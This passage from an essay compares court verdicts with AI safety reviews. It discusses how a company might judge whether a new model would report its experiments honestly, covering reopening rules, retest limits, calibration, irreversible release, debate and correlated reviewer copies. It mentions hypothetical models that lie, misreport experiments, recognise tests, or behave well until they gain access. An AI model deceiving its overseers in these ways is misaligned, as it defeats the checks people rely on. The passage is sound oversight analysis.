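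But a narrow verdict can leave people without guidance, as the wedding cake ruling left florists and photographers. The company still has to decide about tasks that last for weeks. A reviewer could also avoid ever being wrong by giving an answer so narrow, and a list of open questions so long, that the company couldn't use them to decide anything. So the reviewer should say which open questions could change the decision. If the model will run long experiments, its honesty over several weeks matters a great deal, and the company should test that next. The company doesn't need to test whether the model would stay honest after further training until somebody plans to train it.

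In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose a system for revising a safety case as circumstances change. The reviewer could similarly state in advance what would reopen the verdict on the honesty test. The verdict could be reopened if the company finds that the model knowingly misreported an experiment or could recognise the test conversations, if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, or if researchers elsewhere discover a fault in the method behind the test. The rule for reopening should also specify who has to keep the transcripts and hand them over.

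The company should not copy the courts' conditions for reopening a decision, which are strict because the winner needs to rely on the result. Paul could not use his old map because he should have found it earlier, but if somebody finds a neglected transcript in which the new model lied, it hardly matters that they could have found it sooner.

On the other hand, strict finality makes sense for a team whose model has failed. Without it, the team can repeat the test until the model passes, much as the AI researchers in Epoch AI's experiment repeated their training runs. Suppose a dishonest model has a one in ten chance of passing each test. If the team runs five independent versions and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A sensible rule would let the team retest only after changing the model or finding a specific fault in the test, and would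 require it to report every attempt.

The fourth practice is to separate a decision from a belief, as a juror does when she votes to acquit someone she thinks is guilty. Overall safety assessments already allow for something similar, since they give a probability and leave the company to decide whether it is good enough. The idea that a single AI reviewer should report both separately is an inference from the philosophy of acceptance. Its report on the new model might read: "Do not give it the job yet. I think there is an 80 per cent chance that it would report its experiments honestly."

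Reporting both the 80 per cent and the recommendation prevents either from being misread. Researchers who saw only the recommendation might conclude that the reviewer had caught the model lying, and a hurried manager might treat 80 per cent as a pass if no recommendation came with it. The same belief can also support different decisions. If the company only wanted the model to draft notes that a person would check line by line, the two possible mistakes might be about equally bad, and 80 per cent would be more than enough.

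The probability estimate and the decision about whether it meets the standard of proof can still influence each other. In the Quest experiments, people's view of the arguments shifted even before anyone asked them for a verdict, so asking for the probability first may not help much. With AI systems, a company can separate the two steps further by asking one copy of the reviewer for the probability without mentioning the release, and having another copy, or a simple formula, apply the standard of proof. A court can't do this with a judge, who always knows what the ruling is for.

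It is harder to know whether the reviewer's estimate of 80 per cent is reliable. Carlsmith suggests several ways to create test cases with known answers. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them can find them with AI help. They could also keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training and see whether outsiders can use the model to reproduce them. To test judgments about honesty, they could train some models to lie in particular ways, mix them with ordinary ones, and check how many of the models the reviewer rates as 80 per cent likely to be honest actually are. This would provide evidence about the reviewer's judgment, though a model trained to lie may be easier to catch than one that learned to lie by accident.

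### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

A court's verdict partly creates what it declares. Once the judge has found that Nora owns the strip of woodland, Paul has to treat it as hers, even if the old map was right that it was his. This finality is useful because people can rely on it when they build fences or sell timber. By contrast, a verdict that a model is honest does not make it honest. If the model lies, it will go on lying however carefully the company followed its procedure, and nobody benefits from treating the question as closed. An AI reviewer's verdict therefore needs to be firm enough to act on, but has little need to be final.

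The release, by contrast, may be very hard to reverse. Courts can return money and free prisoners, although they often do it late and badly, and they cannot undo an execution. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot collect all the copies. If it keeps the weights but uses the model for safety research, it can switch the model off, but it may not be able to tell which of the year's conclusions the model corrupted. A court that expects an appeal can accept a higher risk of error than a company that will be unable to correct its mistake.

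Companies can sometimes choose a step that is easier to reverse, as the town did when it opened a ferry instead of building a bridge. The new model could begin by repeating experiments whose results people already know, without access to anything it could damage. Carlsmith points out that people can use AI systems for alignment research without handing it over entirely. They could let the work proceed, examine it as it comes in, and intervene when they find a problem. This limits the harm from mistakes that people can see, but it does not help with a model that behaves well until it has more access. The reviewer's opinion therefore matters most at the step the company cannot reverse.

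The release decision also lacks an opponent. In court, the losing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes and a lawyer to find them. The people whom a dishonest model might harm have no lawyer at the company's meeting and may not know that it is taking place. Debate, one of the older proposals for supervising AI, supplies an opponent by having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues think the existing versions do not yet suit safety assessments. Those versions work only if the judge can reliably settle each small point and the points then combine by simple logic, but the results of ten papers that share an assumption do not combine that way. Even so, an AI system assigned only to attack the honesty test would probably find more flaws than one that had to be fair to both sides, and people could confirm the flaws it found.

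Courts also correct mistakes by having several judges hear an appeal, and a company might try to imitate this with several copies of its reviewer. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, and that before they answer, the new model is as likely to be honest as not. If three independent reviewers all say that it is honest, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512/0.520,

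or about 98.5 per cent. That just meets the company's standard of 98. But if the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, their agreement is worth no more than one opinion, and the chance is still 80 per cent. A company that mistook the copies for independent judges would release the model on evidence that fell far short of its own standard.

Real copies of an AI agent do not always agree. The runs that Papailiopoulos studied all came from the same agent but ended very differently. But copies can reach an answer in different ways and still rely on the same mistaken idea.

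Human judges share assumptions too, as the English courts did when they presumed that computers worked properly. But judges do not all learn what they know from a single course of training, and the sub-postmasters eventually found one who looked at the technical records. A company could get closer to this kind of independence by asking a reviewer from another developer, a human specialist who had no part in the test, or a team that studies honesty by a different method. The other developer's reviewer would still have learned from much of the same text.
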